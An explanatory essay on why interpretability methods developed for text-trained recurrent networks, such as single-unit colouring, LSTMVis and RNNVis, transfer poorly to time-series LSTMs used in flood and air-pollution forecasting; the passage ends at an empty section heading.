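# Why interpretability methods built on language data struggle to transfer to time-series recurrent models

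## What are recurrent networks, and what would it mean to interpret one?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. The sequence may be text or a time series, which is a set of measurements ordered in time, such as hourly temperature, share prices or the daily flow of a river. Training adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the network predicts well, but it produces no description of what those weights compute. Interpretability research tries to work that out afterwards.

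Much of the early work on interpreting recurrent networks used text. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that this work had given rich insight into language networks, but objected that interpreting such a network often requires "detailed prior knowledge about the data content". The methods might therefore generalise poorly to other sequences, including time series. This concern motivated their own method, which feeds artificial test signals to single units, but they did not test the text methods on time series. Whether the objection holds depends on the networks' computations and inputs.

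### The update equations

A plain recurrent network keeps its memory in a vector of numbers, the hidden state h_t, where t counts the steps. One entry of that vector is a unit. At each step the network combines the new input x_t with the previous hidden state:

```
h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b)
```

W and U are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants, and tanh squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. The same W, U and b apply at every step. Another set of weights turns h_t into an output, such as a prediction of the next character or tomorrow's river flow. Because h_(t-1) depends on all earlier inputs, each output is a function of all the inputs so far, as Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. The current input alone therefore will not explain what a unit is doing.

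Plain networks are hard to train over long spans, because the training signal tends to shrink as it passes back through many steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM (long short-term memory) in 1997 to deal with this. It keeps a separate store, the cell state c_t, and controls access to it with gates. In the standard form that van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, set out, the update is:

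```
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t-1) + b_f)        forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t-1) + b_i)        input gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t-1) + b_o)        output gate
g_t = tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_(t-1) + b_c)     candidate
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t             cell state
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                       hidden state
```

The function σ squeezes its argument into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each gate is a vector of fractions. The forget gate sets what fraction of each stored value to keep. The input gate sets how much of the candidate, the newly computed content, to add to the store. The output gate sets how much of the store passes to the hidden state, which is the only part of the LSTM's state that the output weights and the next step's gates receive. A unit can therefore hold a large value in c_t while an output gate near zero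 keeps it out of h_t, so anyone interpreting an LSTM has to say which of the two vectors a claim is about.

The 1997 LSTM design had no forget gate. Gers and colleagues added one in 2000 because, without it, the stored values can grow until the network breaks down. The forget gate proved very important. When van der Westhuizen and Lasenby removed the other two gates, the reduced network beat the standard LSTM on several benchmarks.

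### One memory unit, run by hand

Fix the forget gate at 0.9 and the input gate at 0.1, and let the raw input serve as the candidate. What remains is a single memory unit:

```
c_t = 0.9 c_(t-1) + 0.1 x_t
```

Let x_t be a day's rainfall in millimetres, and start from an empty memory.

| Day | Rain x_t | Calculation | Memory c_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 1.00 | 0.90 |
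| 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 20 | 2.66 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.9 × 2.66 | 2.39 |

Expanding the recursion gives c_t = 0.1 x_t + 0.09 x_(t-1) + 0.081 x_(t-2) + ... The memory is a weighted average of past rain in which each day counts 10% less than the day after it.

How long such a memory lasts has a simple answer. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, study a more general "leaky" unit, which keeps a share 1 − α of its old value at each step and takes a share α of new content. The rainfall unit is the case α = 0.1, without the tanh and without feedback from other units. If the input stops, and time runs continuously instead of in steps, the memory decays as e^(−αt). It falls to 1/e of its size, about 37 percent, after 1/α steps. That number of steps is the time constant, here 10. (The step-by-step version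 fades slightly faster and gets there after about 9.5.)

Tallec and Ollivier show that an LSTM's forget gate plays the part of 1 − α and its input gate the part of α, so a memory of about T steps needs a forget gate near 1 − 1/T. Small differences in the forget gate matter a lot. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby calculate that a forget gate of 0.73, typical at the start of training, leaves about 4 percent of a memory after ten empty steps, while a gate of 0.9987 leaves 97 percent after twenty. In a trained LSTM the gates vary with the input, so one unit may hold its content for weeks in one stretch of data and lose it within days in another. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that Ohno and Kumagai later analysed the time scale of the hidden state under more general conditions and found that the forget gate still had the dominant role.

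### The same equations for text and for measurements

The same equations can process text or weather data. Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs on *War and Peace*. Their version of the text has 87 distinct characters, so x_t has 87 entries, with a 1 in the position that identifies the character and 0 everywhere else. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained an LSTM with ten units to predict a river's flow from the previous 365 days of weather. Their x_t has five entries, one for each measured variable, or channel: precipitation, solar radiation, minimum temperature, maximum temperature and vapour pressure. They rescaled each channel by its mean and standard deviation. Only the input x_t and the final layer differ, because the final layer has to produce a character in one case and a flow in the other.

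The change does affect the network internally. Multiplying W by a coded character picks out one column of W, so a given character always adds the same amount to a given unit's input. With a vector of readings, the product is the sum of all five columns, each scaled by one of the day's readings, so many different kinds of weather can add the same amount to a unit's input.

Sequence modelling in general has moved towards designs that process all steps in parallel, especially the Transformer, which relates the steps to one another through a mechanism called attention. Current operational models for river forecasting, however, still rely mainly on recurrent networks, according to *RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026 Google released the code behind the river forecasts on its public Flood Hub, which *The next chapter in flood resilience* (Nearing and Cohen, 2026) describes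 as an LSTM model. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current version reads a year of daily weather and stacks two LSTM layers of 512 units each. A researcher can inspect the memory traces of ten units by eye, but doing so for all 1,024 is impractical. Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* describes a separate model for urban flash floods, which is also a recurrent network with an LSTM unit. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts trained its own model, a standard single-layer LSTM, on 18,588 river basins (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026, *AIFL*).

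Recurrent networks also compete as general-purpose forecasters, mostly through the xLSTM, an extended LSTM with exponential gates and a modified memory. Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026) built TiRex-2 on the xLSTM. It needs a constant amount of computation to update its state as data arrive, whereas a Transformer needs more per update as the history grows. With matched training data, TiRex-2 beat the Transformer forecaster Chronos-2 on one benchmark, but Chronos-2, which has more than twice as many active parameters, had the higher skill score on another. In *StoxLSTM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report leading results for an xLSTM variant on electricity, traffic and solar data. But when Ozer and colleagues compared their Transformer with an LSTM on the same river data and training budget, the Transformer had the higher median score, 0.59 against 0.54, on a scale where 1 is a perfect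 forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow.

### What the memory holds, and what drove the output

Interpreting a network can mean finding out what its hidden state stores or which inputs drove a particular output. *Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020) draws a similar distinction between methods that explain how a network made a prediction and methods that explain why it made that particular prediction.

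On day 6 the rainfall unit holds the value 2.39. This value stores a fading average of rain with a time constant of ten days. We can also describe what produced it, since 0.59 comes from the rain on day 1 and 1.80 from the rain on day 5. These shares are attributions, scores for how much each part of the input contributed to an output, measured here against a period with no rain. If the week had instead been dry until 23.9 mm fell on day 6, the unit would still hold 2.39 and store the same kind of quantity, but the attribution would go entirely to day 6. Neither description can be worked out from the other. The shares are exact in this unit because its update only scales and adds. In units with tanh and gates that change over time, contributions no longer add up so simply, and attribution methods differ in how they divide the result.

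To find out what a hidden state stores, researchers often train a probe, a small model that predicts a known quantity, such as soil moisture, from the hidden state. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, a limit that the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses. Ablation tests for use by switching off part of the network and recording how the output changes. Hasani and colleagues did this to LSTMs with 128 units, one unit at a time. The two methods can give different results when, for example, a unit tracks temperature but every weight leading out of it is zero. A probe will recover the temperature, but ablating the unit will change nothing. Conversely, ablation can show that a unit matters a great deal without showing what it holds.

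Kratzert and colleagues treated these questions separately. They asked how many past days influence the predicted flow, whether any entry of the cell state rises and falls with the water stored in snow or soil, and, where one does, which weather channels drive it. The third question applies attribution to a single entry instead of the output, so one kind of answer can be used to check the other.

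### Finding a pattern and naming it

We know both weights of the rainfall unit, its time constant and its response to any input, but we can't name what it represents without also knowing what x_t measures. The same equation can be read in different ways. If x_t is rain, a hydrologist might take the unit for soil moisture. If x_t is a share price, a trader will recognise a moving average. If x_t is labelled only "sensor 14", the equation is just as clear, but we have no name for the unit. If x_t is 1 whenever a quotation mark appears in a text and 0 otherwise, anyone who can read will say that the unit marks a recent quotation.

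De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, make the same distinction in other terms. A model has structural opacity when people cannot follow its computation, and semantic opacity when they cannot express the steps in terms that experts in the subject use. A clinician may be unable to interpret "timestep 47", they write, but can reason about the "onset of tachycardia", an abnormally fast heartbeat. They argue that a model can have semantic opacity without structural opacity. The unit fed by sensor 14 is a very simple example. Their position paper relies on argument rather than experiment. It covers Transformers and convolutional networks as well as recurrent ones, so if they are right, giving up recurrence would not by itself solve the naming problem.

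*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. Validation needs to be a separate step because a unit's name can fit the data and still be wrong. For example, the "soil moisture" unit might closely track measured soil moisture over a rainy season. But soil also loses water to evaporation, so its moisture should drop faster in hot, dry weather, while this unit loses a tenth of its content per day in any weather.

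Researchers can also work in the other direction, as in probing, by choosing a concept first and then searching the network for a part that matches it. They have a name for the part from the start, but they must define the property before the search begins, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists as a limitation of the method. A probe cannot find a quantity that nobody defined or measured, even if the network depends on it.

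## How were hidden states read in networks trained on text?

In early work on recurrent language models, researchers picked a unit, watched its value rise and fall along a passage of text, and tried to name the pattern. With a probe, researchers instead start from a concept and search the network for it. Karpathy and colleagues used the unit-first approach in 2015, and other groups built tools in response to their work over the next two years.

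### Colouring text by the value of one unit

Karpathy and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character of a text, and chose character-level text because people can read it. They used *War and Peace*, which is about 3.3 million characters of almost plain English, and 6.2 million characters of source code from the Linux kernel, written in C, a programming language with strict rules about brackets. The networks had one to three layers, and the largest single-layer LSTM had 512 units.

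After training, the researcher runs the network over a passage, records one unit's value at every character, and colours each character by that value, from red at −1 to blue at +1. The colours show tanh(c_t), so they reflect what the unit stores before the output gate scales it. The researcher then looks for something the blue characters have in common and, if a shared feature comes to mind, names the unit after it.

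Only this last step requires any knowledge of the text. A program could colour a year of rainfall in exactly the same way. The units that Karpathy and colleagues singled out show how much the reader contributes:

| How the unit's value behaves | Reading | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Starts high and falls with each character until the next line break | Counts the length of the line | The file breaks its lines at a roughly regular length |
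| Turns on between quotation marks | Detects quotations | Quotation marks come in pairs |
| Turns on inside the brackets after `if` | Detects conditions | C puts a condition in brackets after `if` |
| Turns on inside comments or strings | Detects text within code | Which symbols open and close a comment or a string |
| Rises as the code moves to the right | Tracks nesting depth | Programmers indent one block inside another |

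The quotation unit was the most surprising, because it stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters even though training used windows of 100 characters and passed the error signal back no further. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such units first develop on short quotations and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible, because whatever preserves the value from character 50 to character 51 can also preserve it from 150 to 151. But the forget gate has to be very close to 1. If nothing refreshed the stored value, a gate of 0.99 would leave 10 percent of it after 230 characters, and a gate of 0.999 would leave 79 percent.

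Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate's value was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Several units had forget gates that were almost always above 0.9, so those units retained their stored values nearly perfectly. No forget gate stayed below 0.1, so no unit worked purely from the current input. No output gate stayed open or shut. In the first layer, most gates stayed between the two thresholds, which the researchers struggled to explain.

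Computing these statistics doesn't require reading the text, so they would work just as well for a flood-forecasting LSTM. They are coarse, though, because a forget gate fixed at 0.91 and one fixed at 0.999 both count as above 0.9, even though their time constants are about 11 and 1,000 steps. They also don't show what a unit stores.

A comparison with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the 20 before it, gave some indirect support for the names. On *War and Peace*, the best recurrent network had a test loss of 1.077, against 1.195 for the 20-gram model (lower is better). The LSTM was distinctly better at predicting the character that ends a line, which occurs about every 70 characters, well beyond the 20 that the simpler model uses. To predict it, a network probably has to track how far it is into the line, and the line-length unit appears to do so. On the Linux code, the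 LSTM's advantage in predicting a closing brace was small when the opening brace was within 20 characters, and increased with distance up to about 60 characters.

This is good evidence that the network as a whole uses long-range structure, but weaker evidence about the named units, because Karpathy and colleagues did not switch off the line-length unit to see whether the advantage at line endings disappeared. Other units may do some or all of the counting.

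### What share of the units could people read?

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, credit Karpathy and colleagues with showing that people can interpret "around 10%" of an LSTM's memory units with the naked eye. That figure does not appear in the 2015 paper by Karpathy and colleagues or in its 2016 workshop version, which is the one Krakovna and Doshi-Velez cite.

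The likely origin is a blog post of 21 May 2015, in which Karpathy put the share of readable units at "about 5%". That would be about 26 units in a layer of 512, compared with about 51 at 10 percent. Karpathy did not explain how to decide whether a unit counts as readable, and no second reader checked the estimate, so it is best treated as one person's impression.

Karpathy showed four units from an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, chosen because they seemed interesting or interpretable, and said that many others were not. One was active inside web addresses. Another changed steadily between the double square brackets that mark a link in Wikipedia's source text, and Karpathy guessed that the network used it to track its position in the link. Karpathy called many of these conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state spreads its information over many units.

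### Searching for similar states

If a pattern is spread over several units, colouring by one unit at a time will miss it. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, built an interactive tool that works with groups of units. The user selects a phrase and sets a threshold ℓ. The tool collects every unit whose value stays at or above ℓ for the whole phrase, and the user can also require those units to be off just before or just after it. It then searches the data set for other stretches of text with a similar set of active units:

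```
S1    = units at or above ℓ throughout the chosen phrase
S2    = units at or above ℓ throughout a candidate phrase
rank by the size of S1 ∩ S2; in a tie, prefer the smaller S1 ∪ S2
```

Suppose units 3, 17 and 42 are on throughout the chosen phrase. A candidate with units 3, 17, 42 and 60 on has all three, so it ranks above a candidate with only 3 and 17 on. The tool shows the 50 best matches, and the user decides what they have in common.

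Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language of nested brackets, where they knew the nesting depth at every position. When they selected a phrase at the fourth level, the matches were also at the fourth level. They then trained an LSTM with two layers of 650 units on newspaper text. Selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, many starting with different words, and selecting "has invited" returned verb phrases.

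The search uses only the hidden states. Users draw on their own knowledge to choose a phrase that might form a meaningful group before the search, and to recognise afterwards that the matches are noun phrases. To help them recognise this, the tool can colour words by part of speech, using labels from linguists. Strobelt and colleagues had also tried starting from an overview of all the hidden states, but on large data sets this did little to reveal patterns that people could interpret.

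A user who can keep adjusting the phrase and the threshold has many chances to find matches that look coherent. Strobelt and colleagues said the tool could not confirm a hypothesis, and they checked the noun phrases without it. They computed the set of active units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a corpus that linguists had already annotated, and the sets differed enough to separate the two classes. This is much stronger evidence than the list of matches, because the test covered all the labelled phrases and someone else had supplied the labels.

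They also reported that single units with a clear meaning were rare in networks trained on text and biological data, apart from a few that followed quotes, brackets and commas. Such units were easier to find in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where some turned on at the start of a standard chord progression and off when it resolved. Although chords are not words, musicians have names for them and for the common progressions, which may have made the units easier to interpret. The regularity of the data may also have helped.

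A researcher who had trained a network to predict where proteins bind to DNA used the tool differently, mainly for debugging, and noticed, for instance, that one layer used very few of its units. For users like this one, Strobelt and colleagues added support for any number of labelled tracks alongside the sequence. The tracks showed known and predicted binding sites, which experts could not have identified from the DNA letters.

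### Linking units to words

LSTMVis still relies on the user to think of a phrase. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted a description of every unit, including the ones that nobody would pick out by eye. Their tool, RNNVis, measures how much each word tends to change each unit. For an LSTM they use the change in the cell state:

```
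s(w) = average of c_t − c_(t-1) over all steps t where the input is word w
```

The result has one entry per unit. If "not" occurs three times and changes a unit by −0.5, −0.3 and −0.4, the unit's expected response to "not" is −0.4. The changes are averaged because a word's effect depends on the hidden state before it. RNNVis then describes each unit by the words that produce the largest responses, positive or negative. It also groups units and words together, because several hundred word lists are too many to read, and shows each group of units beside a cloud of the words that change it most.

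In an LSTM with 200 units per layer, one cloud contained prepositions such as "with", "for" and "by", and another contained modal verbs such as "would" and "should". A third mixed adjectives, determiners and pronouns. Ming and colleagues also linked these words, saying that they all help to specify the noun that follows. They may be right, but they came up with this description after the words had been grouped, and someone who knows grammar could probably have found a link between many other mixtures of words.

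In a second case, they trained a small GRU, a gated recurrent network simpler than the LSTM, to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The words fell into a positive and a negative cloud, but an expert using the tool noticed that "bad" and "worst" were missing from the negative one, although both occurred in the reviews. The expert suspected that the network handled negative reviews less well, checked the data, and found about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the team balanced the data and retrained the network, the missing words appeared and test accuracy rose from 88.6 to 91.9 percent, though the two scores may not be strictly comparable if the balancing also changed the test reviews. The expert could notice the gap only because English readers expect "worst" among negative words.

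Averaging can hide a word's effect. If a word raises a unit by 0.5 in half of its contexts and lowers it by 0.5 in the other half, its expected response is zero. Ming and colleagues showed that a word's effect depends on context. The word "though" caused a larger shift towards the negative in "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" than in the same sentence with its two halves reversed. Later work on sentiment networks described this kind of accumulation as movement of the whole hidden state along a line, without assigning words to single units.

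The method also needs inputs that recur. "Not" appears thousands of times in a large corpus, so the average draws on many cases, but a day with exactly 3.7 mm of rain and a maximum of 18.2 degrees may occur only once. Ming and colleagues concluded that RNNVis suits only networks for text, and that audio would first need an interpretable representation.

### Trees and Markov models, on text and on heartbeats

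Krakovna and Doshi-Velez tried to read hidden states more systematically, using data that included medical time series. For single units they used decision trees, which predict a unit's value through a series of yes-or-no tests on the preceding characters. A tree turns an impression such as "this unit follows comments" into an explicit rule, but only if people can understand the tests. Such tests are easy to supply for text, because each one checks whether a certain character came before.

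They also combined the LSTM with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a sequence moves among a small number of states, each with fixed probabilities for the next state and for the character it produces. With only ten states, a person can inspect them all. In the combined network, the Markov model contributes first and a small LSTM fills in what it misses. On the Linux code, five LSTM units alone reached an average log-likelihood of −2.54 per character (closer to zero is better), and adding ten Markov states raised this to −2.33. With 20 LSTM units, the gain was only 0.01, from −1.88 to −1.87.

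Krakovna and Doshi-Velez then coloured the text by state. One Markov state marked punctuation and brackets, and another separated comments and indentation from ordinary spaces. The trees showed that most of the ten LSTM units, not just one, tracked comment characters. Some groups were hard to name. In an earlier version of the paper, which also covers Shakespeare, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez describe one group as picking up "some vowels" and another as punctuation except commas.

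A readable summary of a network can lose much of what makes the network useful. In the earlier version, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez summarized a trained LSTM by fitting a 20-state Markov model to its hidden states. On Shakespeare, this model predicted the next character with a log-likelihood of −2.74, worse than the −2.50 of a 20-state Markov model they trained directly on the text.

For the medical test, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez trained the same kinds of model to detect heartbeats from six physiological signals, such as electrocardiograms. With several patients, the best versions of all the models scored almost the same, at about −0.54. The text results include coloured passages and named states, but the medical results are only likelihood scores, with no states named. Naming them may still have been possible, since the paper is only a few pages long and a cardiologist might have recognised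 parts of a heartbeat in the states. Even so, the same method can produce an interpretation on one kind of data and only a score on another. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez also tried converting the signals into discrete symbols, but readers have no shared meaning for a symbol that stands for a range of voltages.

### How reliable were the readings?

All four groups agreed that most units have no clear meaning on their own. Ming and colleagues found that almost every word changes almost every unit, and that one unit may respond strongly to a set of words. Units that track quotations or brackets are therefore a small and unusual part of the network.

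There is no reason to assume that the readable units matter most to the network's predictions. A unit is readable when its pattern matches something the reader can already name, regardless of the size of its outgoing weights. None of the four studies switched off a named unit to measure how much the predictions worsened. Even that test could mislead, because networks often hold the same information in several places. Ming and colleagues found two units that both responded to "buy" and "sell", with opposite signs, and removing one of them might change little.

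A more serious problem is that a name can fit every example and still be wrong, like "soil moisture" for the rainfall unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a single neuron (the counterpart of a unit) in BERT, a Transformer language model, can appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. The same neuron can show different patterns in different collections of text, so its apparent meaning depends on which collection the researcher uses. The illusion also arises for directions that combine several neurons.

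Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the data, since any one dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's representation space. If similar sentences lie close together in such a space, the sentences that score highest along any direction will tend to resemble one another, whether or not the network uses that direction.

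BERT is not recurrent, so the result does not automatically carry over to LSTMs. Colouring a whole passage also shows the reader where a unit is off, whereas top examples include only the text that activates it most strongly. But Karpathy and colleagues trained and interpreted each network on a single body of text, the situation Bolukbasi and colleagues warn about. In a novel, a unit that turns on between quotation marks might be responding to features of speech, such as "I" and "you", rather than to the quotation marks. Both explanations fit nearly every page of *War and Peace*. A letter could help distinguish them, because it is full of "I" and "you" but has few quotation marks. The warning is still relevant, since researchers often use top examples to label learned features, the dictionary entries that a second network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from a language model.

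Defenders of these readings can reply that a unit's name implies predictions that can be tested by counting. For example, a short script could label every character in a test set as inside or outside a quotation and report how often the unit's activation matches the label. Strobelt and colleagues did something similar with their labelled phrases. The illusion means that names need testing on more than one kind of text, not that every name is worthless.

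*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies Transformer neurons that promote one particular next word, which should behave more consistently than neurons in general. The examples for each neuron came from at least two text collections. The researchers linked the neuron to an attention head, a part of the network that brings in information from earlier words, and then switched that head off. The probability of the expected word fell further on prompts where the head had been active than on prompts where it had not. They accept that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's strongest responses all came from one kind of text.

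Interventions can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a network's activity on one input into its run on another and checks whether the output changes as predicted. When the researcher copies only the activity along a chosen direction, the output may change as predicted because the copy activates a normally dormant pathway. The experiment then seems to confirm the researcher's interpretation of that direction, even though the network does not ordinarily use it that way.

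Counting and intervention both require a hypothesis to test, and hypotheses are easy to form with text. A fluent reader can suggest what a unit tracks within seconds of seeing a page coloured by its activations, and a script can often produce the labels to check the suggestion. But false hypotheses are as easy to form as true ones, because people who know a language well can find something in common among almost any ten sentences.

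## What does a word tell an interpreter that a measurement does not?

A unit that responds to "worst" is easier to name than one that responds to 3.7. "Worst" is a lexical anchor, a word or symbol in the input whose shared meaning lets people name what part of a network responds to. Text provides anchors reliably because it uses a finite set of symbols, the same symbol recurs exactly, people share its meaning, and they can see where it begins and ends.

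### Symbols, repetition, meaning and boundaries

A researcher could list a unit's response to every text character used in *War and Peace*, but not to every possible temperature. *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella et al., 2024), which presents a forecasting model that treats readings like words, contrasts the finite dictionary of a language model with the unbounded and usually continuous values of a time series.

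Continuous values also rarely repeat. Lin, Keogh and colleagues (2007) point out in *Experiencing SAX* that the probability of observing any particular real number is zero. Instruments round their readings, so a pulse of 95 beats per minute does recur, but combinations of readings hardly ever do. Five weather channels with only 100 distinguishable levels each would allow 10 billion different daily combinations, and a century has about 36,500 days. Real weather clusters around common values, so near repeats are more frequent than this suggests, but a method like RNNVis would still have very few repeats to average.

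Symbols that come from a finite alphabet and repeat exactly are easy to count and search, but naming what they represent depends on shared meaning. DNA has four letters that recur exactly, yet experts cannot pick out binding sites from the letters alone. By contrast, an electrocardiogram records continuous voltages, but cardiologists share names for the waves that make up a heartbeat.

The shared meaning of words also helps researchers test a name they have given to a unit. With text, they can easily write a passage that fits one possible name but not another. To test whether a unit in a time-series model detects exercise, they need a signal that experts would accept as exercise, and producing one takes knowledge of physiology that most machine learning researchers lack.

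The fourth property is visible boundaries. Spaces and punctuation show a reader where a word starts and stops, but a stream of readings has no such markers. Researchers often use a sliding window instead, taking readings 1 to 100, then 2 to 101, and so on, and group similar windows to find typical shapes. Lin and Keogh (2004), in *Finding or Not Finding Rules in Time Series*, argued that the resulting groups are "essentially random".

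Alexeev, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *On the clustering behavior of sliding windows*, worked out some of the reasons why clustering windows of a time series can fail to find its typical fluctuations. They took the logarithm of Apple's share price over 10,590 trading days, cut it into 100-day windows and sorted the windows into ten groups. The average of every group was an almost flat line. The price moves much less over 100 days than over the full 42 years, so the windows were grouped mainly by whether the price was high or low.

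In another experiment, they joined 30 artificial series of 128 steps each and sorted all windows of that length into three groups. The group averages looked like sine waves, although none of the original series did. Sliding the window had produced each pattern at every possible shift, with no reason to prefer one starting point over another. A researcher who clusters the windows in which a unit is active could get the same artefact. The risk is smaller if the unit always peaks at the same point of a pattern, because the researcher can then line up the windows by the unit's peaks.

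### A heart rate of 95

Suppose a network reads a person's pulse once a minute, and one of its units becomes active at 95 beats per minute. A pulse of 95 could come from a brisk walk, a mild fever or a faulty sensor. Words can be ambiguous too, but anyone who can read can usually tell from the neighbouring words whether "bank" refers to money or to a river. The readings around 95 are just more numbers, so they don't show the cause as readily.

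Those numbers do help someone who knows how a pulse behaves. Walking tends to raise it within minutes, and it falls afterwards. A fever can keep it high for hours. A loose sensor might jump from 70 to 95 between consecutive readings. A motion sensor or a thermometer would help more, but the data set may include neither.

Normalisation adds another difficulty. Many forecasting models rescale each stretch of data before reading it. Chronos divides every value by the average absolute value in its window of past readings, so with an average pulse of 73, a reading of 95 becomes 1.3. Chronos-Bolt, a related model, instead subtracts the window's mean and divides by its standard deviation, as *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) explains. The following invented windows show what each method does to the same pulse of 95:

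| Window | Mean | Standard deviation | 95 divided by the mean | 95 as a standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day at a desk with one walk | 73 | 10 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| A day in bed with a fever | 95 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| A trained runner, mostly resting | 50 | 15 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

Conversely, a scaled value of 1.3 corresponds to a pulse of 95 at the desk, about 124 in bed and 65 for the runner. A researcher who has saved the averages can convert the values back, but "active at 95" may still be the wrong description. The network's input was 1.3, so the unit may respond to a pulse 30 percent above the recent average, whatever that average is. Using one fixed mean and standard deviation for the whole data set avoids this problem, because 95 then always becomes the same number.

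Zero is a partial exception. Dividing by an average leaves zero unchanged, which Ansari and colleagues count as an advantage because zero is often meaningful, as with no sales of a product or no solar power at night. Subtracting the mean shifts zero to a value that varies between series, so it no longer has a fixed meaning.

Much of the meaning in a time series lies in how the values change. A pulse of 95 suggests that someone has started to move if it is rising from 70, but that they have stopped if it is falling from 130. In a recording of a machine's vibration, one displacement conveys almost nothing, while the frequency may point to a worn part. In *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) write that a single reading lacks the "semantic meaning" of a word in a sentence. They based their forecasting model, PatchTST, on this claim but did not test it on people.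 The claim seems right for most readings, though a body temperature of 41 degrees means something to any doctor without the readings around it.

Recurrence makes the pulse example even harder to interpret, because a unit that is active when the pulse is 95 may be responding to the previous ten minutes of readings. A unit in a language network may also be responding to earlier input, but there the researcher can read the preceding words.

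### Channels have names

In one respect, measurements are easier to interpret than text. Each channel of a time series measures a named quantity, such as "wind speed" or "sulphur dioxide". Many language networks instead receive each word as an embedding, a vector of learned numbers whose individual coordinates usually have no obvious meaning.

Researchers have used a word intrusion test to measure how much a coordinate means to people. In the version that *SPINE* (2017) describes, people see the four words with the highest values on one coordinate, plus a random fifth word, and pick the odd one out. This should be easy if the four words have something in common. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) gave a similar test to three judges, whose average agreement was 57 percent for ordinary embeddings and 71 percent for sparse ones, in which most entries are zero.

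Even this test relies on lexical anchors, because the judges look at words rather than coordinates. Someone could run the same test on a time-series unit, using four windows that excite it and one random window. People might well spot the random window and still have no name for what the other four share.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020) take advantage of named channels in *Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast*. They worked with researchers who used recurrent networks to forecast air pollution at 16 monitoring stations in Hong Kong. The inputs were hourly readings of 15 quantities, including wind speed, sulphur dioxide, and airborne particles up to 2.5 micrometres across (PM2.5) and up to 10 micrometres across (PM10). The team divided the surroundings of each station into 40 areas, which allows up to 600 channels, such as nitrogen dioxide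 within 10 km to the east.

Shen and colleagues argued that LSTMVis and RNNVis "cannot be directly applied" to forecasts made from many channels of readings. With so many channels, it is hard to discover how each one relates to the hidden states. The readings are also correlated, and neither tool was designed to show how a channel's importance changes over time. Shen and colleagues did not claim that the readings lack meaning, and they did not report trying either tool on their data.

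Their replacement, MultiRNNExplorer, relates units to ranges of values. For each channel, it sorts the time steps into the lowest quarter of readings, the middle half and the highest quarter. It then collects a unit's outputs in each group and compares them with the unit's outputs overall:

```
strength = largest of KS(all, low), KS(all, middle), KS(all, high)
```

KS is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose a unit's output is below 0.2 in 50 percent of all hours but in only 10 percent of the hours with high PM2.5. The gap at 0.2 is 0.40, so the strength is at least 0.40. Gaps that are not statistically significant count as zero. In one network, unit 92 gave clearly different outputs for low and high PM2.5 but nearly identical ones for low and high sulphur dioxide, and unit 93 did the reverse.

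The ranges partly replace words. An exact reading may never recur, but "high PM2.5" occurs in a quarter of all hours, and anyone who works on air pollution understands it. A range describes only the current reading, so it leaves out change over time. A unit that responds whenever PM2.5 is rising, at any level, could therefore get a low score.

Correlation between channels causes a more serious problem. PM2.5 and PM10 usually rise together, so a unit that depended only on PM10 would score highly for both. Shen and colleagues chose their method partly because altering one channel at a time works poorly when channels are correlated, but comparing ranges does not separate correlated channels either.

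### What the air-pollution experts could conclude

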